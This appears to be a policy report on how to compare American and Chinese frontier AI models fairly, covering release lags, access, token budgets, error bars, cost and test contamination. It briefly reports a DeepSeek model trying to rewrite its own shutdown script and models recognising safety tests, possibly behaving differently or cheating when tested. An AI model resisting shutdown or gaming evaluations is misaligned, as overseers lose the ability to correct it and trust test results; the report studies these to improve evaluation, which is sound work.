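Release dates therefore understate the American lead whenever American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release their models. The table shows how much the choice of date can matter. For each pair of dates, it gives the lag in months between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, which could both build complete exploits unaided.

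| Counting from | To GLM-5.3's announcement | To the release of its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' access to Mythos Preview, 24 February | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview, 7 April | 4.2 | 4.7 |

The 4.2-month figure uses the same kind of date for both models, the date of announcement. The 6.1-month figure mixes two kinds, an internal date for one company and the date of a public download from the other. Comparing the laboratories would require the date Z.ai's own staff began using GLM-5.3.

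Public comparisons have left out other American systems or added them late. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no score. On 23 June, a week after GLM-5.2 came out, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was still debating how best to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Epoch warns that its four-month estimate may be too low because leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

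Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai, has made the same argument from the Chinese side. In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, he warns that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many models they have not released. He has no inside knowledge of those companies, and the warning helps Chinese developers argue for more computing power. Still, his claim carries some weight because competitors rarely volunteer that their own side looks stronger than it is.

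Some delays happen before a model is trained. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January to gain time for work on safeguards. That shortens the American lead in internal models as well as in released ones.

### Unreleased Chinese models

Much less is known about what Chinese developers hold back. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, explains that they have had a strong reason to release early, because wide use of their open models leads to improvements, which attract more users. A short delay before release is therefore plausible, but Chinese developers rarely publish the dates that would confirm it.

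DeepSeek's risk policy, published on 3 December, suggests that the delays will grow. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the company sorts its unreleased models into three tiers. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the tier depends on how a model compares with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek gives separate approval for offering a model online and for releasing its weights.

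| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least level with the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Risk analysis and mitigation, tests without outer safeguards, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least level with the leading closed models | Analysis showing a margin of safety, approval by the ethics committee |

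The DeepSeek models most likely to stay closed are therefore the ones that have caught up with the American frontier in a dangerous area. An evaluator who tested only downloadable models would be unable to measure DeepSeek's progress just as its models caught up.

MiniMax has gone further by restricting some abilities in the public version of M4 and will offer them only to selected research institutions in China, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. In MiniMax's own tests, M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes and attacked the company's infrastructure. Foreign evaluators who test the public version may therefore underestimate the full model's abilities.

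### Getting access to Chinese models

Evaluators can run an open-weight model themselves, use the developer's service, or rent access from another company that hosts it. Running it themselves gives them the most control, because the weights do not change during testing and the test questions stay private. Other researchers can also download the same model to check the result.

It also takes a lot of hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed format that stores each parameter in one byte. In that format, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory needed for the text the model is working on. Few universities can set aside that much equipment for one test.

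Compression or a mistake in the set-up can lower a model's scores. CAISI chose the eight-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, to check that nothing had gone wrong. Any evaluator who hosts a rival country's model should do the same, because an unexplained low score will otherwise look like bias.

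Renting access to a hosted model is cheaper than buying the hardware to run it. Epoch AI's data includes results for Chinese models hosted by the American companies Fireworks and Together, and lists the host's name beside the model's. Other comparisons would benefit from naming the host too, because hosts may compress or configure the same weights differently.

How evaluators access a model matters most for safety tests. According to ChinaTechNews, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12 per cent with them. The first figure is relevant to people who download the model, and the second to people who use it online.

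Evaluators can't download a closed model such as Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's flagship. CAISI did not use any Chinese developer's service for its GLM-5.2 report, and an evaluator who always followed that practice could never test Qwen4-Max. One reason to avoid a developer's service is that the developer would see the questions, which could spoil a private benchmark like PortBench. But CAISI already accepts that risk when it sends questions to services that run American models. It could test closed Chinese models on public benchmarks and keep its private ones for models it can run itself.

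Timing can also restrict access. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, and they could run only selected tests because of how the model was hosted. Waiting would have allowed a fuller assessment, but officials in Washington were already discussing bans and sanctions that week. Evaluators can publish early results, clearly marked as preliminary, and repeat the work once they have the weights.

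### Getting access to American models

Outside evaluators cannot download the best American models, so they depend on the developers' cooperation. CAISI accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. It did not test any model, Chinese or American, with its trained refusals removed.

CAISI ran its ability tests with the American models' outer safeguards off, so ordinary researchers cannot repeat them. If a university ran the same hacking tasks on the public version of GPT-5.5, the safeguards might block some of them, and the university might record a lower score and conclude that the Chinese model was closer to GPT-5.5 than CAISI had found. An evaluator should therefore state which version it used. Developers can also give some testers early access, and Epoch AI's data includes versions of GPT-5.5 labelled "pre-release".

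Chinese evaluators face much higher barriers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China or Hong Kong, and OpenAI began blocking API access from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China. China's own internet controls also block ChatGPT. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use model outputs to develop competing models, which is a particular concern for institutes that both build and test models, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

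Chinese and Hong Kong universities have still tested American models, including GPT-4, Claude 3, o3 and GPT-5. But anyone who uses an unofficial reseller cannot be sure which model is answering, or at what setting. If the reseller substituted a cheaper model, American models would look weaker than they are. These testers also cannot expect OpenAI or Anthropic to switch off safeguards for them, so Chinese measurements of American models' hacking ability are probably too low.

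Government evaluators can more easily get access to models from developers in their own country. The Chinese institute CAICT works with an industry alliance to recruit companies for its safety tests, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in the newsletter ChinAI. CAISI, its American counterpart, has help from American developers and can also download most leading Chinese models, but CAICT has no comparable way to examine GPT or Claude. If Chinese developers publish fewer weights, CAISI's position will become more like CAICT's, with each institute knowing less about the other country's models than about its own country's.

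### Models built on another country's weights

Epoch AI gives each model the nationality of the organisation that developed it, which is simple for most models but not all. Epoch's data on American and Chinese models lists Google DeepMind as both American and British, while its later data on open and closed models lists Google DeepMind as American only.

Open weights make the problem harder because anyone can train a downloaded model further and release the result under a new name. Luong reports that by March 2026 Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Many Chinese laboratories themselves initially built on Meta's open models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

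Counting a model derived from another developer's weights by its latest developer can hide a gap between countries. If an American startup downloads Kimi K3, improves it slightly and releases it a week later, the best "American" open-weight model will be about a week behind the best Chinese one, even if no American company could have trained it from scratch. In 2023 the same rule would have given Chinese developers credit for Meta's training. For a comparison of what each country can build, a derived model should count towards the country that trained the original, with any improvement credited separately. If the original scores 60 and the new version 66, the second developer has contributed six points. If a company borrows only a published design and trains its own weights, the model should count as its own.

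The right country label for a modified model can depend on whether a study measures ability or behaviour. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions censored in China. Most of the model's ability came from DeepSeek, but Perplexity had changed its political answers. A study of ability should therefore class R1 1776 as Chinese, while a study of political slant should list it separately from both countries' original models.

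A ministry that bans Chinese models has to decide whether the ban covers an American product built on Chinese weights. Such a product may also have inherited weaknesses from the original model, such as poor resistance to hijacking. Buyers should ask the supplier which weights it started from and then test the finished product, since further training can repair an inherited weakness or introduce a new one.

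## Running the tests on equal terms and comparing cost

Careful testers can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. On 8 July 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. In a joint assessment that UK AISI and CAISI published two weeks later, it scored 24 per cent. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in twenty, so a change in the set-up may have contributed. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, says that consistent practices for such evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

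### Settings behind a single answer

Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each of a model's weights. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory a model needs but can make its answers slightly worse. CAISI tested the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, so its scores probably reflect the performance Z.ai's users get. A tester who wanted to measure the model's best performance would use the 16-bit version. Only OpenAI and Anthropic can choose the precision for GPT and Claude, respectively.

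Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the probabilities the model produces. At a low temperature setting, it nearly always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely tokens more often. Another setting, top-p, limits the choice to the most likely tokens, whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. CAISI used the developers' recommended values for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which protects a tester against accusations of choosing bad ones.

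Reasoning effort is harder to equalise. In its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI ran the OpenAI models at "xhigh" and Claude and DeepSeek at "max". These are the companies' own labels, and two models at their top settings may generate very different amounts of text before they answer.

The wording of the prompt also affects scores. The prompt from Z.ai that raised mathematics scores by 5 to 10 per cent asks only for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Some of the gain may come from making answers easier for the marking software to find. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2 would have fallen from third to last among the five models on OTIS-AIME. The mathematics scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match those CAISI published in May, so CAISI probably did not rerun those models with Z.ai's prompt. Using each developer's preferred prompt is fair, provided the tester makes the same effort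 to find one for every model.

### Reproducing a known result

CAISI reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores before relying on its own results for GLM-5.2, and it did the same for DeepSeek V4 Pro using only GPQA-Diamond. A score well below the developer's usually points to a fault in the test setup, such as a damaged download, answers cut off too early or a conversation format the model was not trained on. The tester should find and fix the fault before running anything else.

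The check catches only large faults. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and CAISI's standard error on it is about two points, so a mistake that lowered the model's score by three points would often go unnoticed. The benchmark also tests short answers, while the largest gaps in CAISI's results are on long tasks done by agents. A set-up can work perfectly for science questions and still mishandle the model's commands or discard its reasoning between steps.

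A tester should therefore also reproduce an agent result, though this is harder. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because its system prompt, scaffold and token budget differ from theirs. To reproduce a developer's score on that benchmark, CAISI would have to use the developer's scaffold for the check, then switch back to its own to compare models.

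### Scaffolds and repeated attempts

Researchers at Princeton ran DeepSeek-R1 in several scaffolds in 2025. For GAIA, a test of general assistant work, Princeton HAL's *DeepSeek R1* lists a score of 30.3 per cent in one scaffold and 24.9 per cent in another that cost about twice as much to run. For SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Princeton HAL's *DeepSeek R1 (May 2025)* lists a score of zero in both scaffolds, which cost $2.19 and $57.62 to run.

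Using a common scaffold, as CAISI does, keeps differences between scaffolds out of the comparison. The scaffold may still suit one developer's models better than another's, because developers train their models with particular tools. For a company buying a finished coding assistant, the better comparison is between products, each with its own scaffold.

Allowing more attempts per task can widen or narrow the gap between two models. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Five attempts raise chances of 50 and 30 per cent to 97 and 83 per cent, so a lead of 20 points shrinks to 14. They raise chances of 10 and 5 per cent to 41 and 23 per cent, so a lead of five points grows to 18.

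Testers may also let a model submit several answers within one attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six OpenAI and Anthropic models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission added 9 points when the models got no feedback and 25 when the software told them whether each answer was right. Resubmission with feedback resembles hacking, where an attacker can see whether an exploit has worked, but it is a poor model of legal advice.

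### Weighted tokens

An agent's token count depends heavily on whether the tester counts repeated text every time the model receives it. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the scaffold resends the whole conversation at every step. In a 50-step run, the model receives the text from the first step about 50 times. Developers store the repeated text and charge much less for it.

CAISI's budget allows for this by weighting each kind of token differently. Output counts in full. Unique input, which is text the model has not seen before in the run, counts at 23 per cent, and total input, including repeats, counts at 2 per cent. The table applies these weights to a hypothetical run.

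| Kind of token | Number | Weight | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 150,000 | 100% | 150,000 |
| Unique input | 400,000 | 23% | 92,000 |
| Total input | 6,000,000 | 2% | 120,000 |
| Sum | | | 362,000 |

The run fits within the 500,000 weighted tokens that CAISI allows on SWE-Bench Verified. McFadyen and colleagues, at UK AISI, count all input and output tokens equally, and by that count the same run used 6.15 million. The limit of 2.5 million that AISI used for its narrow hacking tasks would have stopped the run less than halfway through. CAISI's limit is therefore more generous for this run, even though the number is one fifth of AISI's.

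The weights used in the budget resemble American prices. For GPT-5.4 mini, new input costs 17 per cent as much as output, and stored input costs 1.7 per cent as much. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures are 50 and 0.4 per cent. Equal weighted budgets therefore represent roughly equal effort at an American developer's prices.

### Equal budgets for models that need more text

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. No model completed AISI's 20-hour network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

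A low token limit could make the gap look smaller or larger than it is. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million, they could complete tasks that take a person 14 hours. If the leading American models also use extra tokens better than Chinese models do, a low limit understates the American lead. But if a Chinese model reaches the same answers by using more tokens, a low limit overstates it.

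AISI's own comparison of open and closed models seems robust to this. When AISI raised the limit on its narrow tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each Chinese model still matched the same American one. That result covers only hacking, and the wider study by McFadyen and colleagues included no Chinese models.

The argument for equal token budgets is that extra text takes time and money, so a model that needs twice as much is less useful. One objection is that tokens are a poor measure of cost because their price varies between models. By AISI's figures, a 100-million-token attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Claude run costs as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. An attacker with a fixed sum might well prefer the 71 runs, unless the first failure would alert the victim.

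McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing all models at the same series of budgets and publishing the whole curve. Readers can then choose the budget that suits their problem and see whether a score was still rising when the test stopped. The extra spending is worthwhile only on some tests. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, though the sample had just 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points.

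A tester who can run the tests with only one token budget should at least report how many of each model's failures came from running out of tokens. If the limit ended 30 per cent of the Chinese model's runs and 2 per cent of the American model's, the scores partly reflect the token limit.

### Unequal elicitation

Even with identical settings, testers may know one model better than another. AISI thinks its untuned set-up slightly understates the abilities of open-weight models. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had a similar problem in 2025, when it spent about one working day on each DeepSeek and Qwen model, less than on some earlier models. It also wanted to give Qwen2.5-72B a larger token budget, but the service hosting the model was too unreliable.

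Prompts tuned on one model do not always suit another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on others. Western institutes mostly develop their methods on the American models they test most often, so any bias probably favours those models. Nobody has measured its size, but the effect of Z.ai's prompt shows that one overlooked instruction can change a score by more than the whole gap between models on an easy test.

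Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) makes elicitation experiments and debugging regular steps in running an evaluation. For a comparison between countries, the tester should also spend the same number of staff hours on each model and publish that number. Tuning should use separate practice tasks, because a set-up adjusted on the scored tasks will do better on them than on new ones. To check for remaining bias, the tester can spend an extra week on one Chinese and one American model and see which improves more.

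### Refusals

Refusals and failed attempts look the same in a final score, but they have different causes. Suppose a model refuses 10 per cent of the tasks and solves 60 per cent of the others. Its score is 54 per cent if refusals count as failures and 60 per cent if the tester leaves them out. With one extra column, a results table can show both the first figure, which describes what an ordinary user would get, and the second, which is closer to what the model can do.

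DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, mainly those that involved working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI repeated the refused tasks a few times until the model complied. Repeating tasks is reasonable in a test of ability, as long as only refused tasks get extra attempts. CAISI's ability tests removed another source of refusals by switching off the American models' outer safeguards.

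### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes remark in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. In June 2026, Neo Research, a Singapore safety laboratory, measured how often they do this in invented scenarios that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports rates of nearly 80 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus, 60 per cent for Kimi K2.6, 39 per cent for GLM-5.1 and 17 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low rate to weaker reasoning. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the rates for Chinese models had been near zero a few months earlier.

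These percentages depend heavily on the scenario. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) measured the same behaviour in a different experiment and found rates below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Kimi K2.6 was one of the four exceptions, but its rate was far below 60 per cent. Contrived scenarios about shutting down an AI are probably much easier to recognise than ordinary requests.

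A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Li and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and newer closed models did better than older ones from the same company. But transcripts written by Claude looked more like real use to every model judging them, and changing which models wrote the transcripts could change the ranking.

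The Next Web's article conflates recognising a test with behaving differently because of it. The risk of distorted results is greatest in safety tests. If models behave better when they notice a test, Claude's results will be inflated more than DeepSeek's because Claude notices more often. In ability tests, a model might hold back or look for a way to cheat. Testers can reduce the problem by building tasks from real work, and they should report how often each model mentioned being tested. That count is more complete for open-weight models, since American developers usually show outsiders only a summary of a model's reasoning.

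### Error bars on small tests

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The 95 per cent margin of error is about twice that. The table gives the margin, in percentage points, for a single run of each of five tests that CAISI uses.

| Test | Questions | Margin at a score of 50% | Margin at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
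| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 30 | ±18 | ±11 |
| SMT 2025 | 58 | ±13 | ±8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | ±7 | ±4 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 | ±6 | ±3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 489 | ±4 | ±3 |

CAISI's published errors on OTIS-AIME are much smaller. It gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 97.1 per cent with a standard error of 1.2 points, which is consistent with 204 correct answers out of 210, or seven runs through the 30 problems. Repeating the test averages out random variation in the model's sampling, but it doesn't show how the model would do on 30 different problems of the same kind. The standard error for that estimate is between 1.2 and 3.1 points, depending on how consistently the model fails the same problems.

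GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent on the same test, with an error of 0.0 because the formula gives zero whenever a model makes no mistakes. When a model gets all *n* answers right, a better guide is that its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 10 per cent for 30 problems.

Long agent tests have the fewest attempts. Kimi K3 completed AISI's network attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 to 45 per cent. The range for an American model that succeeded six times is 26 to 88 per cent. Two equally good models would show a gap as large as the one between these two about 6 per cent of the time. For the gap between Kimi K3 and the model that succeeded seven times, the figure is 2 per cent. The number of steps completed is more informative than the success rate, because even failed runs add to it.

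Tests also become imprecise when they are too easy for the models. In UK AISI's narrow hacking set, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks, which would take a person up to 12 hours. AISI could therefore say little about the maximum length of task these models could handle.

Because both models answer the same questions, a tester can often detect a smaller difference than the margins of error on their separate scores suggest. Suppose that on 285 tasks the American model solves 30 that the Chinese model fails, and the Chinese model solves 15 that the American model fails. The American model leads by 5.3 points. If the models solve around half the tasks, treating their scores as unrelated gives a standard error of about 4 points for that lead, but counting only the tasks on which they disagree reduces it to 2.3. In AI 800-3, NIST recommends a more general method,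 using statistical models that can often measure the uncertainty more precisely, and demonstrates it with 22 AI models and three benchmarks. Other people can count the disagreements or apply NIST's method only if evaluators publish the results for each task.

### Price per token and cost per solved task

The House Homeland Security Committee lists cost among the main reasons American companies adopt Chinese models, along with customisation and near-frontier performance. Developers advertise prices per million tokens, and CAISI used these prices in May 2026.

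| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Stored input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek is cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini for output and stored input but more than twice as expensive for new input. At these prices, the invented run in the weighted-token example would cost about $1.30 on DeepSeek and $1.40 on GPT-5.4 mini. Which model is cheaper can depend on whether the scaffold uses stored input. If it failed to, the same run would cost $10.96 on DeepSeek and $5.18 on GPT-5.4 mini.

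The models also use different numbers of tokens on the same task, so CAISI compared their costs on tasks that both had solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. CAISI left out PortBench because its method could not yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. In September 2025, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models cost 35 per cent more on average than a comparable American model, according to MeriTalk, so DeepSeek had become more competitive on cost.

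CAISI's choice of GPT-5.4 mini is open to criticism. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The cost filter removes expensive American models from a comparison meant to establish whether American models are more expensive. CAISI itself rated DeepSeek equal to GPT-5 overall, yet its filters excluded GPT-5.

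In CAISI's defence, a buyer looking for good value would also ignore overpriced models. GPT-5.4 mini was a close match in ability, rated 749 to DeepSeek's 800, a difference within the margin of error. The result is useful to a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model from either country, but it does not show how much a company would save by replacing a leading American model with DeepSeek.

AISI compared the cost of each Chinese model with that of the older Claude model that matched it on hacking tasks, using the developers' advertised prices. It calculated the cost per task only from tasks that both models solved every time.

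| Models compared | Work | Claude | Chinese model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | One solved task | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | One solved task | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | Network attack, 100 million tokens | $85 | $46 | 1.8 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Network attack, 100 million tokens | $85 | $1.19 | 71 |

Every model uses the same number of tokens in the network attacks, so the cost ratios there reflect only price. DeepSeek's cost advantage over Opus 4.5 falls from 71 times in those attacks to 45 times per solved task, which suggests that it used about 1.6 times as many tokens per solved task. GLM-5.2's advantage over Opus 4.6 is larger per solved task, so it probably used fewer tokens. Both inferences assume that the mix of input and output tokens was similar in the two kinds of work.

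DeepSeek V4 Pro was thus 45 times cheaper than an American model in one government's comparison and sometimes more expensive in another's. The results differ mostly because one comparison used Claude Opus 4.5 and the other used GPT-5.4 mini. Prices had probably changed too. At CAISI's May prices, 100 million tokens would cost at least $1.45 even if all of them were stored input, which is more than AISI's $1.19. Princeton's data show how much prices can matter, since running DeepSeek-R1 on a web research test cost $18.18 at one price list and $6.62 at another, with the same accuracy.

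The two institutes counted only tasks that both models solved, so neither included the cost of failures. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost per solved task is *c*/*p*. A model that costs $1.00 per attempt and solves 80 per cent of tasks therefore costs $1.25 per solution, while one that costs $0.60 per attempt and solves 40 per cent costs $1.50. If checking each attempt also takes $5 of an employee's time, the costs per solution rise to $7.50 and $14. Cheap models are therefore most attractive where software can check the work, as in much of programming.

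Advertised prices may also differ from what a user pays. AISI did not run the open-weight models through their developers' own services, and it warns that real computing costs may vary. A company that runs a model on its own chips pays for them even when they are idle, so its cost per task depends mostly on how much of the time it uses them.

Not every Chinese model is cheap. The Decoder noted in July that Kimi K3 cost much more to run than other open models. *Not a Monolith* (2026), a study of how Chinese models cooperate, had planned to use Moonshot's earlier K2.6 but switched to the older K2.5 because K2.6 was too expensive and slow. Each K2.6 answer cost $0.14 and took 288 seconds, compared with $0.004 and 80 seconds for K2.5. Generating 500 answers one at a time would have cost $70 and taken 40 hours with K2.6, compared with $2 and 11 hours with K2.5.

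## Checking whether a score reflects ability or preparation for the test

Even a carefully run test can give a misleading score if the developer prepared the model for it. In 2026 people mostly suspected Chinese developers of doing this, partly because CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro were much less favorable than DeepSeek's own. American developers have also prepared for tests and picked their best scores, and some of the clearest evidence of contamination concerns their models.

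### Four ways to inflate a score

| Cause | What the developer does | What a tester would see |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Trains the model, often by accident, on text that contains the test's tasks or answers | The model can recite tasks or answers, and it scores lower on new tasks of the same kind |
| Training aimed at a known test | Has the model practise that type of problem in that format | The model recites nothing, but it does worse when the format changes |
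| Selective reporting | Publishes only the tests on which the model does well | Other testers get the same scores on those tests and lower ones elsewhere |
| Distillation | Trains the model on a stronger model's outputs | The model is strong where the stronger one answers fully and weak where it refuses |

Contamination makes a score an inaccurate measure of skill. Selective reporting can create a false overall picture even when every published score is accurate. Practice and distillation are harder to judge, because a model that practises repairing software gets better at it. They mislead people who assume the model is equally good at tasks it never practised.

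A low score on a private test could be a sign of contamination, practice or distillation, but the test could also be harder.

### DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compared V4 Pro with five other models on 22 tests. On the 21 tests with scores for both V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, V4 Pro won eight and lost 13, usually by a few points. CAISI concluded that, on DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's own tests, however, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

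DeepSeek wrote that V4 Pro's reasoning trailed the best models by about three to six months. In its internal tests of agents, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Opus 4.5, a model five months older. DeepSeek did not itself claim a gap of only two months, so the two organisations disagreed by less than the figures of two and eight months suggest.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's list includes many tests of mathematics, coding and web search, but no hacking test and no abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CAISI's hacking exercises and by 17 on ARC-AGI-2. Both organisations ran GPQA-Diamond and got almost exactly the same score for V4 Pro, 90 per cent. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, although a developer may also leave out hacking tests because it doesn't want to advertise its model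 to hackers.

The test set-up also affected scores. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6 per cent for V4 Pro and 80.8 for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74 and 79. DeepSeek ran its model in its own framework, with up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens. CAISI used its standard agent and a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens. The gap between the two results is larger for V4 Pro, perhaps because DeepSeek had tuned it to its own framework, or perhaps because CAISI's limit cut off a model that needs more text. Counting the runs that hit the limit would help to show which.

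### A public test and a private one

People who argue that Chinese developers prepare for tests usually compare scores on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, with scores on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on the public test (74 to 79) and by 16 on the private one (44 to 60). GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.6 by four points on the public test and by 18 on the private one. CAISI stressed that PortBench is "uncontaminated" when it disputed Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2's coding. Developers cannot train on tasks they have never seen, so preparing for the public test would make the gap smaller there than on PortBench.

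However, American models show the same pattern. The table gives CAISI's scores, in per cent, for all the models it ran on both tests in its May and July reports.

| Model | Country | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | US | 90 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 87 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 81 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 79 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 75 | 42 |
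| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 74 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | US | 73 | 41 |

Opus 4.6 trailed GPT-5.5 by two points on the public test and 18 on the held-out one, so the argument used against DeepSeek would also apply to Anthropic. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, scored almost exactly the same as V4 Pro on both tests, which suggests that PortBench separates strong models from middling ones more sharply than SWE-Bench Verified does. The tests also involve different work, and a model that hasn't seen any of the answers can still be better at repairing software than at rewriting it.

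The result also depends on which American model is used for comparison. Opus 4.8's odds of success are about 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on both tests, so by that measure the gap between them does not widen. The widening between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 is uncertain. If Opus 4.6's margins of error were like those of Opus 4.8, chance alone would change the gap by 11 points or more about one time in seven, or less often if the models tend to fail the same tasks.

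It may be that every developer prepares for SWE-Bench Verified and that small American models are often distilled from larger ones. If so, the public test overstates the ability of models from both countries, and the comparison gives no reason to discount the Chinese models' scores in particular.

### Matched tests and memorised answers

A cleaner experiment needs a new test that matches the old one except that it is newer. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built one for GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems that nearly every developer then reported scores on. They showed writers examples from GSM8k and asked for new problems of similar difficulty, which became a private test called GSM1k. To check that the two sets matched, the researchers showed people four old problems and one new one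 and asked them to pick out the new one. People chose correctly in 21.83 per cent of 1,205 attempts, when guessing would have succeeded in 20 per cent.

Some models lost up to 8 percentage points on the new test. The drop was consistent across several families, including Microsoft's Phi and the French company Mistral's models. Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate GSM8k's problems word for word. Models that were more likely to do so tended to lose more, which points to memorisation. Frontier models lost little or nothing, and even the worst-affected models could solve many new problems. School arithmetic no longer separates leading models, but nobody has published an equally good experiment comparing Chinese and American software agents.

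Such an experiment would need a private twin of SWE-Bench Verified, built from similar projects and marked in the same way. The evaluator would then calculate:

extra drop = (Chinese public score − Chinese private score) − (American public score − American private score)

A figure well above zero would mean that the public test overstates the Chinese model's ability more than the American one's. If the models solve around 60 per cent of the tasks, detecting an extra drop of 8 points at the usual 95 per cent threshold takes about 580 tasks in each set, and detecting 5 points takes nearly 1,500. Fewer tasks would be enough if both models tended to fail the same ones. ARC-AGI-2 is an easier place to start, because it has public tasks of the same design as the semi-private ones CAISI used.

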